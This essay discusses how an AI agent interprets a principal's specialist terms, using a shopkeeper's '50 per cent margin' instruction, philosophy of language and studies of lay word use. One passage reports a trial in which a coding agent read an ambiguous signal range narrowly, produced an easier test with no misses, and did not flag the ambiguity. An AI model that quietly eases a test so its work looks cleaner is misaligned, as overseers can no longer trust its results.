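# How an AI agent should read specialist terms in a principal's instructions

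## Why one technical word can have several meanings between a principal and an agent

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Law and economics have long used these terms for pairs such as a homeowner and an estate agent, or a company and its buyer. Now that language models can operate browsers, spreadsheets and payment systems, the agent can be software. The principal types an instruction in ordinary language and the software carries it out, often with nobody watching the steps in between. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which applied the idea of principal and agent to AI systems, separated the principal's task of deciding what she wants from her task of conveying it to the agent, and technical words cause trouble in the second.

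An AI agent may have several principals at once. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. It also distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and calls for care about people's deeper interests and intentions, so the action an instruction calls for may differ from its literal wording.

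A specialist term is a word with a settled sense within a trade, profession or organisation that outsiders may not share. Some fields write these senses down. The international standard vocabulary for systems and software engineering contains 5,381 definitions, and *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) used it to test language models. Other senses hold only inside one document. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in a particular exhibit. "Agent" is itself a specialist term with several senses. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), economists often use it for any actor, AI researchers typically use it for a program that maps inputs to outputs, and the industry takes advantage of the everyday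 idea of someone with initiative in its descriptions.

### A 50 per cent margin

Suppose the owner of a small shop has stock that cost her $40 an item. She tells an AI agent with access to her till system to reprice it "at a 50 per cent margin".

In accounting, a percentage margin is profit divided by selling price. Many people outside accounting use the word for what accountants call markup, which is profit divided by cost. If a principal asks an agent to price a product that costs $40 at a 50% margin, the accounting meaning gives a price of $80, because the $40 profit is half the selling price. If the principal means markup, the profit should be half the cost, or $20, and the price should be $60.

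The gap between the two prices grows with the percentage. For a cost c and a rate r (written as a fraction), the accountant's sense gives a price of c/(1 − r) and the markup sense gives c(1 + r), a difference of cr²/(1 − r). On a $40 item, the difference is 44 cents at 10 per cent, $5.14 at 30 per cent and $20 at 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, the two prices are $400 and $76. A shopkeeper whose rates are low could therefore use the word in her own way for years without anybody noticing.

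People who teach pricing are familiar with the confusion between markup and margin. Farm Credit Canada's *Markup vs. margin*, written for the food industry, warns that some people believe the two are the same. Penn State Extension gives the example of an item that costs $5.00 and has a 30 per cent markup: it sells for $6.50, and its margin is 23 per cent. AccountingTools' *The difference between margin and markup* explains that mixing them up leads to prices that are substantially too high or too low, and so to lost sales or profit. These sources are good evidence that the lay usage exists, but because they are teaching materials rather than surveys, they give little indication of how common it is.

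Accountants' own usage also varies a little. In *What is the difference between gross margin and markup?*, Averkamp defines gross margin as an amount of money, net sales minus the cost of the goods sold, but adds that some people use the term to mean a percentage of sales. The words "50 per cent" in the shopkeeper's instruction rule out the amount of money, but they fit both percentages.

### Four candidates for the meaning

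The agent has to enter one number in the till. Four senses of "margin" are candidates for fixing that number.

The intended meaning is what the shopkeeper had in mind when she used the word. The specialist meaning is the one used by people in the word's field, here accountants. The reasonable reading is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take the word to mean, given her earlier messages, her price files and the kind of shop she runs. The default meaning is the one a model learned in training and uses when nothing in the context changes it. Wu and Xiao reveal it by withholding a document's definition of a term and recording how the model answers.

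Often all four coincide and no question arises. Small changes to the case pull them apart, as the prices below show.

| The case | Intended meaning | Specialist meaning | Reasonable reading | Default meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She uses "margin" for markup, and nothing the agent can see shows it | $60 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| She uses "margin" for markup, and her price list from last year, under the heading "50% margin", has $20 goods at $30 | $60 | $80 | $60 | $80 |
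| She is a trained accountant, her books work out margin on the selling price, and the model learned the word mostly from loose usage | $80 | $80 | $80 | $60 |
| She is a trained accountant, but the only price list in the folder comes from the shop's last owner, who used "margin" for markup | $80 | $80 | $60 | $80 |

Any two candidates give different answers somewhere in the table. The entries for the reasonable reading are the most open to argument. For instance, where the agent has only the bare instruction, someone who knows how often shopkeepers confuse the two words might hesitate over $80. More context can move the reasonable reading away from what the principal meant, as it does with the last owner's price list, where the agent draws a sensible inference from real evidence.

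The principal's intended meaning can also be too vague to determine a single price. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a synthesis of research from nine fields, lists starting to speak before forming a determinate meaning as one source of misunderstanding. A shopkeeper who picked up "50 per cent margin" at a trade fair may have no formula in mind, only a wish for a healthy profit. Or she may want whatever her accountant would mean by the phrase, which philosophers call deference. In that case, the price she intends is $80, although she could not have worked out the figure herself.

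### Vagueness, missing details and disobedience

Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a listener arriving at a different meaning from the one the speaker intended. The difference must be material, meaning that it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. A price of $80 where the shopkeeper meant $60 is clearly a material difference. But at a 10 per cent margin, in a shop that rounds to whole dollars, both senses of the word give $44, so there is no misunderstanding, even though the two parties still attach different formulas to it.

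Vagueness is a different problem. If the shopkeeper asks the agent to reprice the stock "soon", the word has no exact limit, and both parties know it. Abbaschian classes both "soon" and jargon without a shared definition as wording that permits more than one interpretation, but the two differ considerably for an agent that has to act. Tuesday and Wednesday may both be soon enough, and a choice in the middle is usually safe. "Margin" has two precise senses, with nothing acceptable in between. An agent that splits the difference and sets a price of $70 gets a margin of about 43 per cent and a markup of 75 per cent, which is wrong in either sense.

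An agent has a fair chance of discovering a missing detail or an ambiguous reference when it tries to carry out an instruction. "Book a flight" without a date leaves an empty box on the airline's form. OpenAI tells its models to fill in such missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives an example of an ambiguous reference, in which a user asks a research assistant for the top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors may share. The search returns several Peter Clarks. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of what goes wrong in agents' work, lists "click this button" on a screen with several buttons, and a music student's complaint that "this is too slow", which could refer to the playback, the pace of learning or the timing of a segment. By contrast, when there is a cost on file and a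 percentage in the instruction, the pricing formula runs without an error and returns a number.

An agent disobeys when it understands the instruction and does something else. Suppose the agent knows that the shopkeeper wants $80, judges that too high for the neighbourhood, and enters $60. The shelf label would be the same if the agent had mistaken "margin" for markup in good faith, so nobody could tell from the label alone whether it had disobeyed or misunderstood. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) reports a trial in which two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, received the same instruction about simulated signals, which specified a signal-to-noise ratio "in [7,50]". Codex drew its signals from the whole interval and recorded one missed detection, at 7.97, close to the lower limit. Claude Code interpreted the range more conservatively and produced a cleaner, easier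 test in which the pipeline missed nothing. Neither agent flagged that the instruction could be taken in two ways. The paper calls the instruction ambiguous, and it also calls Claude Code's behaviour goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a capable system pursued a different goal from the one it was given. The first description weakens the second, because if the instruction really did permit both interpretations, Claude Code may simply have misunderstood it.

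### Why neither side sees a gap

The margin case is peculiar because the instruction looks complete and precise to both parties. The shopkeeper has given a number and a business word, and the agent has a cost, a percentage and a formula, so neither sees a reason to ask.

The result may not reveal the error either. In a user study, *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), one participant asked an agent for a spreadsheet and got a survey. The participant called it "completely different from what I wanted", and the mistake was obvious at a glance. But $80 and $60 both look like plausible prices for an item that cost $40, so the wrong one is easy to miss. Abbaschian argues that the size of a divergence and the ease of recovering from it are separate quantities. A large error may produce obvious inconsistencies, while a small but consequential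 one can leave an exchange looking ordinary.

People are also poor at noticing that others use a word differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 participants questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each question came up twice, and participants gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not guessing. Two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. When asked how many people in a hundred would share their answer, participants estimated about two thirds across most of the range of actual agreement, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. The experiment did not test trade vocabulary, and a shopkeeper may well know that accountants have their own terms. But that knowledge helps her only if she suspects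 that "margin" is one of them, and the experiment suggests that people do not readily suspect such differences.

Wu and Xiao found that a model's stated confidence does not reliably indicate the errors it makes when a local definition is missing, so the agent's confidence offers little protection either.

### What the default meaning is worth

A model's default meaning for "margin" comes from text that other people wrote. Ejaz and colleagues assume that developers train leading models on standards documents as well as on forums and informal documentation, where people use terms loosely. They call this assumption reasonable but do not test it. If it is right, the default mixes careful and careless usage, and nobody chose the mix to suit the shopkeeper.

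This is why the default has no authority of its own. None of the people who wrote that text is a party to her instruction. Suppose she switches to another company's model, which tends to read the word as markup where the old one tended to read it in the accountant's sense. It would be odd to conclude that she has now asked for a different price when her words, trade, files and wishes haven't changed.

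The default is still a useful starting point because it is evidence of how others have used the word, but one relevant document can outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that seven writers in ten use "margin" as accountants do. An agent that knows nothing else about the shopkeeper then has odds of 7 to 3 in favour of $80. It then opens last year's price list and finds the $20 goods priced at $30. If such a list is, say, twenty times as likely to come from someone who means markup, the odds become 7 to 60, or about a 90 per cent chance that $60 is right.

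A spreadsheet function computes what its maker built it to compute, whatever the user imagined, so one might object that an agent's default reading of a term should also count. It does count when the principal knows about it and relies on it. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may have learned its habits and may word her instructions to suit them. The default is then part of what she meant and of what a reasonable reader would take her to mean. A shopkeeper who has never thought about how the model interprets "margin" isn't relying on its default, so the default doesn't affect what he meant.

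The other three candidates cannot be set aside in this way. The price she had in mind matters because the shop and the stock are hers. The established sense matters because she chose the word, and her accountant, suppliers and bank may rely on that sense when they see it in her records. The reasonable reading matters because the agent can act only on what it has some means of knowing. If she means $60, writes a word that accountants would take to mean $80, and leaves no evidence of how she uses it, these reasons support different prices, and the agent cannot settle the matter by arithmetic.

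## What a speaker means and what a specialist word means

When the shopkeeper writes "50 per cent margin" with $60 in mind, she uses a word that has a meaning among accountants, and she also means something by it herself. Philosophers of language disagree about how far the accountants' meaning determines hers. One can argue from some of the best-known work in the field that she has asked for $80, whatever figure she expected. The argument starts from the fact that people often use words that only specialists fully understand, and still talk about the right things.

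### Speaker's meaning

According to Grice's *Meaning* (1957), a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. The wave means something because it works only if the driver recognises that the policeman wants him to stop. Likewise, the shopkeeper means "add half the cost" by her instruction if she intends to get the agent to add half the cost by getting it to recognise that she wants this.

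She also wants the new prices to cover her rent. On Grice's account, this is not part of what she means, because she expects it to result from the new prices and not from anyone recognising her intention. An agent that read "50 per cent margin" as whatever price would cover the rent would be pursuing her objective while ignoring what she meant.

Grice acknowledges that what a speaker means on one occasion may differ from the standard meaning of her words. He was also sympathetic to explaining the standard meaning by what people intend when they use the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* reports that many readers attribute this view to him, and that his later work refined it significantly. If the view is right, the accountants' sense of "margin" comes from accountants' intentions, and we need a further argument to show that those intentions determine what the word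 means in her message.

According to Grice, a listener should assume that a speaker intends what people normally convey by the words, and should accept another meaning only with good reason. One such reason Grice gives is that the speaker never knew the general usage, which may be the shopkeeper's situation. If doubt remains, the listener can consider which meaning fits the speaker's evident purpose. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Purpose helps less with "margin", because a sensible shopkeeper might want either price.

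### Speaker's reference and semantic reference

Saul Kripke drew a similar distinction for reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. In his *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), two people see a man in the distance and take him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" one asks, and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The man is Smith. The semantic reference of "Jones" is still Jones, but the speaker's reference is Smith, the man they are talking about. Kripke explains the difference by two intentions the speakers have, a general one to use "Jones" for Jones and a specific one, on this occasion, to talk about the man over there. They believe both intentions pick out the same man, so they notice no conflict.

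The shopkeeper could be in the same position. She intends to use "margin" as business people do, she intends to have this stock priced at cost plus half, and she believes these amount to the same thing. But she may instead have used "margin" to mean markup every day for twenty years. In that case, her general intention differs from the accountants', and she has made no mistake within her own version of the language.

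Kripke distinguishes ambiguity from cases where a speaker means more than the words do. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* retell his example of a burglar who tells his partner that the police are around the corner, meaning that the two of them should leave. The words keep their usual meaning, and the burglar conveys something extra. "The cops are inside the bank" is ambiguous because "bank" has two meanings, and the listener has to choose one. If enough shopkeepers use "margin" for markup, the word may have two meanings, like "bank", instead of one, like "Jones".

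Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, calls the distinction "alleged" and professes not to believe in it. The margin case depends only on Grice's more modest point that a person can, on a particular occasion, mean something her words do not normally convey.

### Words that depend on experts

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, so his concept could not have determined which trees the word applied to.

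He reinforced the point with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where pots and pans are usually made of molybdenum and the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum" are swapped. When an ordinary person on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth, neither of whom knows any metallurgy, say "aluminum", everything in their minds may be the same, but they are talking about different metals. A metallurgist from either planet could easily tell the metals apart.

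Putnam explains this as a division of linguistic labour. People who wear or sell gold rings need the word "gold", but they can rely on others to test whether a ring is really gold. The community therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam hypothesises that every linguistic community has some such terms, which ordinary speakers can use only through "structured cooperation" with the people who know the criteria. He compares these words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

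Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the idea from words to thoughts. His thought experiment has three steps:

1. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
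2. Now imagine that the patient's body, experiences and behaviour are the same up to the moment he speaks to his doctor, but that he lives in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, so the patient there has no beliefs about arthritis at all. The two patients think different things, although the only difference between their situations lies in how other people use a word.

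Segal notes in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions* that philosophers now often call this patient Alf. Burge defends a form of externalism, the view that facts outside a person help determine what she thinks. Putnam had concluded that "meanings" are not in the head. A reviewer of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds that slogan misleading and argues that meanings are in the head, but that the outside world helps determine which meanings they are.

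If Burge's conclusion applies to the shopkeeper, it is harder to separate what she means from what the specialist term means. Her wish for a "50 per cent margin" would itself be a wish for what accountants call a 50 per cent margin, even though she calculates it with the wrong formula.

### The argument for $80

Put together, these ideas support the following argument.

1. The shopkeeper intended to use "margin" as a word of the language she shares with other people.
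2. In that language, accountants fix what "margin" applies to.
3. So she told the agent to charge $80.
4. An agent should do what its principal tells it to do.
5. So the agent should charge $80.

The argument is appealing partly because the agent doesn't need to know what the shopkeeper privately understands. It would also give the same answer for every principal who types the same words. But its three premises can each be challenged, for different reasons.

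### Whether she intended to use the shared language

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson argued that people can communicate without sharing a language in the usual sense. His title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a play by Sheridan, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her listeners understand her easily. Davidson describes this using two "theories", or ways of interpreting someone's words. The listener's prior theory is how he is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and his passing theory is how he actually interprets her on this occasion. For communication to succeed, the passing theory must match the one the speaker intended him to use, but speaker and listener can have different prior theories.

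Davidson insists that the passing theory gives the literal meaning of the words, however briefly it lasts. He calls this "first meaning" and identifies it by ordering the speaker's intentions from means to ends. The shopkeeper types the phrase so that the agent will take her to be asking for cost plus half, so that the shelf label will show $60, so that she can pay the rent. Her first meaning is cost plus half. If the agent's passing theory gives the phrase the same meaning, then on this occasion "50 per cent margin" literally means a 50 per cent markup, whatever it means to accountants. "Margin" and "markup" sound a little alike and are both pricing terms, so using one for the other is much like saying "epitaph" for "epithet".

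This objection is strong when the agent has evidence of how she speaks, such as last year's price list, but much weaker when the agent has only the instruction. Mrs Malaprop's listeners can work out what she means because her words are absurd in their standard sense and sound like the ones she wanted. An $80 price for an item that cost $40 isn't absurd, so it gives the agent no sign that the principal meant something else.

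Davidson limits what a speaker can mean. Humpty Dumpty cannot mean "a nice knockdown argument" by "glory", because he knows that Alice has no way of interpreting him like that. Davidson writes that a speaker can give a word a new meaning if she believes, "and perhaps" is justified in believing, that the listener has adequate clues. Unlike Humpty Dumpty, the shopkeeper believes that she will be understood, but she may not be justified if she has given the agent no clue. In the preceding essay in *The Essential Davidson*, Davidson accepts that speakers can be wrong about what their own words mean for this reason. He also concedes that when people order coffee or direct a taxi driver, they may know so little about the listener that they can only expect a standard interpretation. An agent on its first day in the shop is in much the same position as the taxi driver.

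Lepore and Ludwig report that Michael Dummett, another philosopher of language, objected that Davidson's attack on shared languages would undercut Davidson's own programme. They add that it is often unclear whether the two men seriously disagreed. An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if a shared language is not strictly necessary for communication, it is usually the best evidence an agent has about what a stranger's words mean.

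Externalists have a more direct reply, based on Alf's reaction to his doctor. Alf accepts that he was wrong, rather than protesting that by "arthritis" he meant something wider, which his thigh really has. This suggests that he and the doctor were talking about the same disease all along. A shopkeeper who says "So I've been working out my margins wrongly" reacts the same way. She was talking about margin in the accountants' sense and had a false belief about how to calculate it.

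A defender of private meanings can answer that Alf's remark was true under his own concept, and that the doctor only taught him to use the word differently. This fits Burge's story less well, because Alf gives up a belief as well as a way of speaking. It would better fit a patient who replies that he has always used the word for that sort of ache and still has the ache. Both kinds of patient are easy to imagine, so the philosophical argument cannot establish in advance which kind of speaker the shopkeeper is.

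The shopkeeper's case also differs from Alf's. Alf is right about nearly everything to do with arthritis and wrongly extends the term to one further case, whereas a shopkeeper who has always divided by cost gets every percentage margin wrong. The more of her calculations follow another formula, the stranger it becomes to say that she has the accountants' concept but always misapplies it.

Suppose Burge's conclusion does hold for the shopkeeper, so that her wish for a "50 per cent margin" is a wish for the accountants' 50 per cent. She also wants to add half of what she paid, and she could express that wish without the word "margin", so experts on the word have nothing to correct in it. Similarly, Alf still wants to know what is wrong with his thigh after he stops calling it arthritis. The shopkeeper would then have two conflicting wishes, and the agent would still have to decide which one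 her instruction expressed.

### Whether accountants fix what "margin" applies to

Putnam thought that some words, such as "chair", do not depend on experts. His main examples of words that do are the names of metals and trees, where specialists can discover which things belong together and ordinary speakers can be wrong without knowing it. The accountants' definition of margin as profit divided by price is a convention rather than a discovery, and another trade could adopt a different one.

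"Arthritis" is a closer parallel, because Alf's mistake concerns a definition that he could have found in any dictionary. But McKinsey argues that neither the arthritis case nor Burge's other type of example shows that Putnam's result applies to all general terms. Dierig (2025) argues in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* that Burge's Twin Earth argument for externalism fails, but that Putnam's thought experiment can support a convincing one. So even a committed externalist needs a further argument to extend the conclusion about "gold" to "margin".

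One way to do that is to apply Putnam's own test, which is whether ordinary speakers' use of the word depends on cooperation with the people who know the criteria for it. The shopkeeper's use plausibly does when she reports her margins to a bank, because the bank will read the figures in the accountants' sense and she has good reason to want them read correctly. When she writes price labels, she consults nobody, and she would carry on in the same way if there were no accountants. Unlike Putnam's gold buyers, who turn to an expert when in doubt, she has no doubt to resolve. However, people who teach pricing treat the use of "margin" for markup as a mistake to correct, which suggests that at least part of the business community does defer to experts. Surveys can show how many laypeople use a technical word loosely, but not how many of them would accept correction.

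A further difficulty is that "margin" may be ambiguous. Putnam notes that theorists usually treat a word with several senses as if it were several words with invisible subscripts, so that "rabbit₁" is an animal and "rabbit₂" is a coward. Similarly, "margin₁" could be profit divided by price and "margin₂" profit divided by cost. Accountants may have complete authority over what margin₁ means, and contract law may presume that a technical word has its technical sense, but neither fact settles which of the two words she used.

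### Whether an agent should do what its principal tells it

The argument uses "tell" in two senses. In the step that gives $80, what the shopkeeper told the agent is what her words mean in the shared language. In the premise that an agent should do what its principal tells it, "tell" more naturally refers to what she was trying to get across. When a burglar tells his partner that the police are around the corner, he means that they should leave. If the partner understands every word but keeps filling his bag, we wouldn't say that he did what he was told.

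A case that Davidson takes from Keith Donnellan is closer to hers, because the words don't fit what the speaker has in mind. Jones says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man he wrongly believes killed Smith. Davidson holds that the words keep their ordinary reference and that Jones nevertheless refers to the man he has in mind. Suppose Jones then asks a clerk for the file on "Smith's murderer", and the clerk knows both whom Jones means and who really did it. A clerk who silently hands over the real killer's file follows Jones's words but doesn't give him the file he wants. A more useful clerk would bring the file Jones wants and mention the mistake.

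The clerk, however, knows what Jones wants, while an agent given only the instruction does not know that the shopkeeper wants $60. The gap between what she said and what she wanted shows that $80 would be a bad result for her, but not that the agent could have avoided it.

There is also a reason to take principals at their word. If agents treated every specialist term as open to a private meaning, a principal who wanted the accountants' margin could no longer get it by asking for it, and would have to add the formula each time. Principals can rely on public meanings without knowing the details, and some use specialist terms only for this reason.

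### Two shopkeepers and one sentence

Two shopkeepers each tell an agent to reprice a $40 item "at a 50 per cent margin". One runs a franchise, and her contract requires a 50 per cent margin, in whatever sense accountants give the phrase. She has never learned the formula and copies the words from the contract. The other owns her shop outright and has always set prices by adding half to what she pays, which she calls a "50 per cent margin".

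Suppose that both women, if asked to guess the new price, would say $60. The franchisee's guess is a false belief about what the contract requires. At $60 she makes $20 on each sale, a margin of 33 per cent, and is in breach. She defers to the experts, as Putnam does about elms, so she means $80. The owner's figure of $60, however, comes directly from the rule she attached to the word.

The argument for $80 works well for the franchisee, who intends to use the public word, leaves its application to accountants, and wants the agent to do what the words require. It fails for the owner, who doesn't rely on an accountant to set her prices and wants a result that the accountants' sense of the word would prevent.

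A speaker can also defer on only part of a term. The owner might accept her accountant's advice that the cost of an item includes delivery to the shop. If delivery raises the cost from $40 to $42, her price goes up to $63, because she still adds half the cost. She has deferred on "cost" but kept her own rule for "margin", so an agent that classed her as either deferring or not deferring would get one of the two words wrong.

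### The correction test

The two women differ in how they would respond to correction. If someone told them what accountants mean by a 50 per cent margin, and that it makes the price $80, the franchisee would keep the word and accept the new price, saying "Then charge $80". The owner would say "Then I should have called it markup, charge $60", because she would change the word rather than the price. Alf responds as the franchisee would, since he goes on using "arthritis" as his doctor does and drops the belief about his thigh.

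The test concerns what she meant when she gave the instruction. An agent can use evidence to judge how she would probably respond, without having the conversation. A contract that contains the phrase is evidence for keeping the word, while years of prices at one and a half times cost are evidence for keeping the result. A past statement of how she uses the word is also strong evidence, though Grice points out that a speaker who has announced an unusual use of an expression may later slip back into the familiar one.

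A correction can also change what a speaker asks for, so her answer may point to the wrong original meaning. The owner meant $60, but when she hears "$80" she may remember that the shop across the road charges $85 and decide that she likes the higher price. The franchisee meant $80, but when she hears it she may fear for her sales and ask for $60 until she can renegotiate the contract. An agent that wants to know what either woman meant has to separate "Is that what you had in mind?" from "Is that what you want now?" For labels it has not yet printed, it should act on her current request.

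The wording of the correction also matters. If someone tells her "You are using the word wrongly", she may defer to the expert, perhaps out of embarrassment, and agree to a price she never wanted. Alf was also talking to an expert, his doctor, and few patients argue with a doctor about the definition of a disease. Telling her "Accountants would make that $80, and adding half the cost would make it $60" leaves both answers open.

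The test fails when the speaker has no settled view, as with the shopkeeper who picked up the phrase at a trade fair. Nothing in her history fixes what she would say, so she may choose $80 if she hears that figure first and $60 if she hears the other first. Grice describes a similar case, in which a reader asks a philosopher to explain an obscure passage in his own work. The philosopher is deciding how to take what he wrote more than remembering what he meant. The shopkeeper's answer is also a decision. It gives the agent a price to charge from now on, but it doesn't show that the agent misread her earlier message, because that message didn't express a definite price.

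## What the principal understood and what the principal wanted

The correction test separates speakers by how they would react to learning that accountants use "margin" differently. An agent that cannot discuss this with its principal can start from research on other laypeople, most of which concerns medicine and law. This research gives a fair idea of how often laypeople understand a specialist term in a different sense, but it is less clear on whether they were trying to use the term as specialists do.

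### Patients and doctors

Boyle (1970), in *Difference Between Patients' and Doctors' Interpretation of Some Common Medical Terms*, compared multiple-choice questionnaires from 234 outpatients and 35 doctors. For each term, he counted the patients who chose the same definition as most of the doctors. The two groups differed significantly on every term except "a good appetite". Among the patients, 86 per cent could describe arthritis accurately, but only 37 per cent could describe diarrhoea. Most (77 per cent) could define the intestine, but only 20 per cent could define the stomach. Patients may have done worse on the more familiar word because people use "stomach" for the whole belly at home, where this causes no confusion.

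Boyle also showed patients four outlines of the body, each with an organ in a different place. Across eight organs, the patients picked the right outline about half the time, according to *How accurate is patients' anatomical knowledge*, a later study of the same subject. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

Boyle suggested that records of symptoms may be unreliable unless someone cross-examines the patient, particularly in computer studies. The shopkeeper's agent is in a similar position to those computers, since it receives a word from a layperson and may give it the expert's meaning.

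Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, surveyed 215 adults with no medical training about thirteen phrases at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair. A die roll decided whether each person read the phrases or heard an actor speak them. The format made a significant difference for only two phrases.

| Phrase | What the doctor means | Participants who understood it |
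|---|---|---|
| The results of your cancer screening are negative | No sign of cancer | 96% |
| Your tumour is progressing | Bad news | 79% |
| Your nodes are positive | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neuro exam is grossly intact | Good news | 41% |
| The findings on the X-ray were quite impressive | Usually bad news | 21% |
| Have you been febrile? | Feverish | 9% |
| I am concerned the patient has an occult infection | A hidden infection | 2% |

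More participants thought an "occult infection" had something to do with a curse than knew it meant a hidden one. Plainer wording helped, but not everyone understood it. Only 11 per cent understood the medical abbreviation "NPO", while 75 per cent understood its plain equivalent, "nothing by mouth".

The sample was not typical of the country. It consisted of fairgoers willing to enter a university research building, and 65 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. But education was associated with understanding of only two of the phrases. Lay usage also seems to change. In a 2001 British survey of 105 adults, only 52 per cent knew that a "progressing" tumour was bad news, and 43 per cent understood "positive nodes". Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that Covid testing has since taught the public what "positive" and "negative" mean in medicine, although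 the two countries may also differ.

Someone who has never heard "febrile" probably realises that she doesn't know it, but everybody knows "impressive", so a patient has no reason to suspect that a doctor means something else by it. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for labelling misunderstandings between doctors and patients, has separate labels for specialised terms with no everyday equivalent and for everyday words with a special medical sense. In the consultations it is based on, the speakers always cleared up misunderstandings caused by specialised terms.

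"Chronic", like "margin", belongs with the everyday words. *Doctors must avoid jargon when talking to patients, royal college says* (Rimmer, 2014) reports a warning from the Royal College of General Practitioners that doctors often use "chronic" to mean persistent, while lay people commonly take it to mean "severe". If a man who hurt his back yesterday asks an agent to book him an appointment for "chronic back pain", the agent could easily put him on a three-month waiting list for a long-term pain clinic, and the booking form would accept the request.

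Experience with a word is not a reliable sign that someone uses it as specialists do. *Divided by a lack of common language?*, a study of how people understand terms for back pain, found that people who had received treatment knew a few specific terms better but generally had similar misconceptions to people who had never had back pain. Likewise, an owner who has run a shop for twenty years may not work out margin on the selling price.

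Most of these figures call for caution because Gotlieb and colleagues tested what people understand when a doctor speaks, whereas here the shopkeeper is speaking. Hardly any layperson will use the term "occult infection" when instructing an agent. The more useful evidence for an agent taking instructions concerns words that laypeople use themselves, like "stomach" and "chronic".

### How well people think they know a word

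Kominsky and Keil (2014), in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, ran four experiments on what they call the misplaced meaning effect. In this effect, people overestimate their knowledge of word meanings because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to determine exactly what a word applies to. Putnam knew he could not tell an elm from a beech, but the effect suggests that many people in his position would not have realized they couldn't.

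The first two experiments in *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* found the effect in both children and adults, more strongly in young children. The third found that adults are explicitly aware that outside knowledge is available. In the fourth, adults judged themselves accurately on a different task about language, which rules out general overconfidence as the explanation.

Gotlieb and colleagues, however, found that more confident participants were more likely to be right. Both results can be true, because a person can be surer of the words she knows better and still be too sure of nearly all of them. A principal's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she uses a term as specialists do, and she is unlikely to volunteer a definition of a word she thinks she knows.

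### Deference or private use

A wrong answer in a survey does not show whether the speaker was trying to use the specialist's meaning or a private one. Gotlieb and colleagues asked participants what a doctor would mean by each phrase, so those who answered wrongly were trying to give the doctor's meaning, like the franchisee who guesses $60. Boyle's results are closer to private use, because his patients used their own sense of "stomach" when they reported symptoms. Even so, some of them might have accepted a doctor's correction, as Burge's patient did.

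The best evidence of deference comes from law. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested the common assumption among American judges that the public takes the words of a law in their ordinary, non-technical sense. Their five studies, with 4,365 participants in all according to the abstract, found that people regularly take terms in laws to have technical legal meanings. Participants believed that legal experts know what the terms mean, and deferred to their interpretations. Tobia and colleagues present this as a test of Putnam's division of linguistic labour. It is a good test because it covers whether people defer to experts on a word's meaning as well as whether they know its definition.

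The participants also considered whether the text was a law and whether the term was a legal one, which limits how far the result extends to instructions. Readers expect a statute to contain lawyers' language because lawyers wrote it. The shopkeeper writes her own message and has no similar reason to think she is using accountants' language. The franchisee does have such a reason when she copies a phrase from her contract, because she knows where the phrase came from.

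Deference also requires experts who agree. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about access to a computer, Justice Barrett's majority opinion treated "access" as a technical term, while Justice Thomas's dissent gave it its ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result. A layperson who deferred to the Supreme Court on "access" would have had no settled meaning to adopt until the Court voted.

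Kominsky and Keil's results also fit an odd kind of deference, in which someone relies on experts for the exact meaning of a word while believing that she knows it herself. She would say "I know what a margin is", as the owner does, but respond to correction as the franchisee does. An agent should therefore give more weight to where a principal got a phrase and how she has used it than to her own view of how well she knows its meaning.

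### Three things to separate

Suppose the agent has worked out that this shopkeeper is the owner, who uses "50 per cent margin" to mean cost plus half. By that meaning, the price is $60. But she wants this stock to pay the month's rent of $5,000, and she expects to sell 200 items. To cover the rent, she needs $25 of profit on each, and so a price of $65. She also doesn't know that the shop across the road charges $85. If she did, she would ask for $75.

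So one instruction can be read as giving three different prices, not counting the accountants' $80. People who want an agent to do "what she really wants" may have any of the three in mind.

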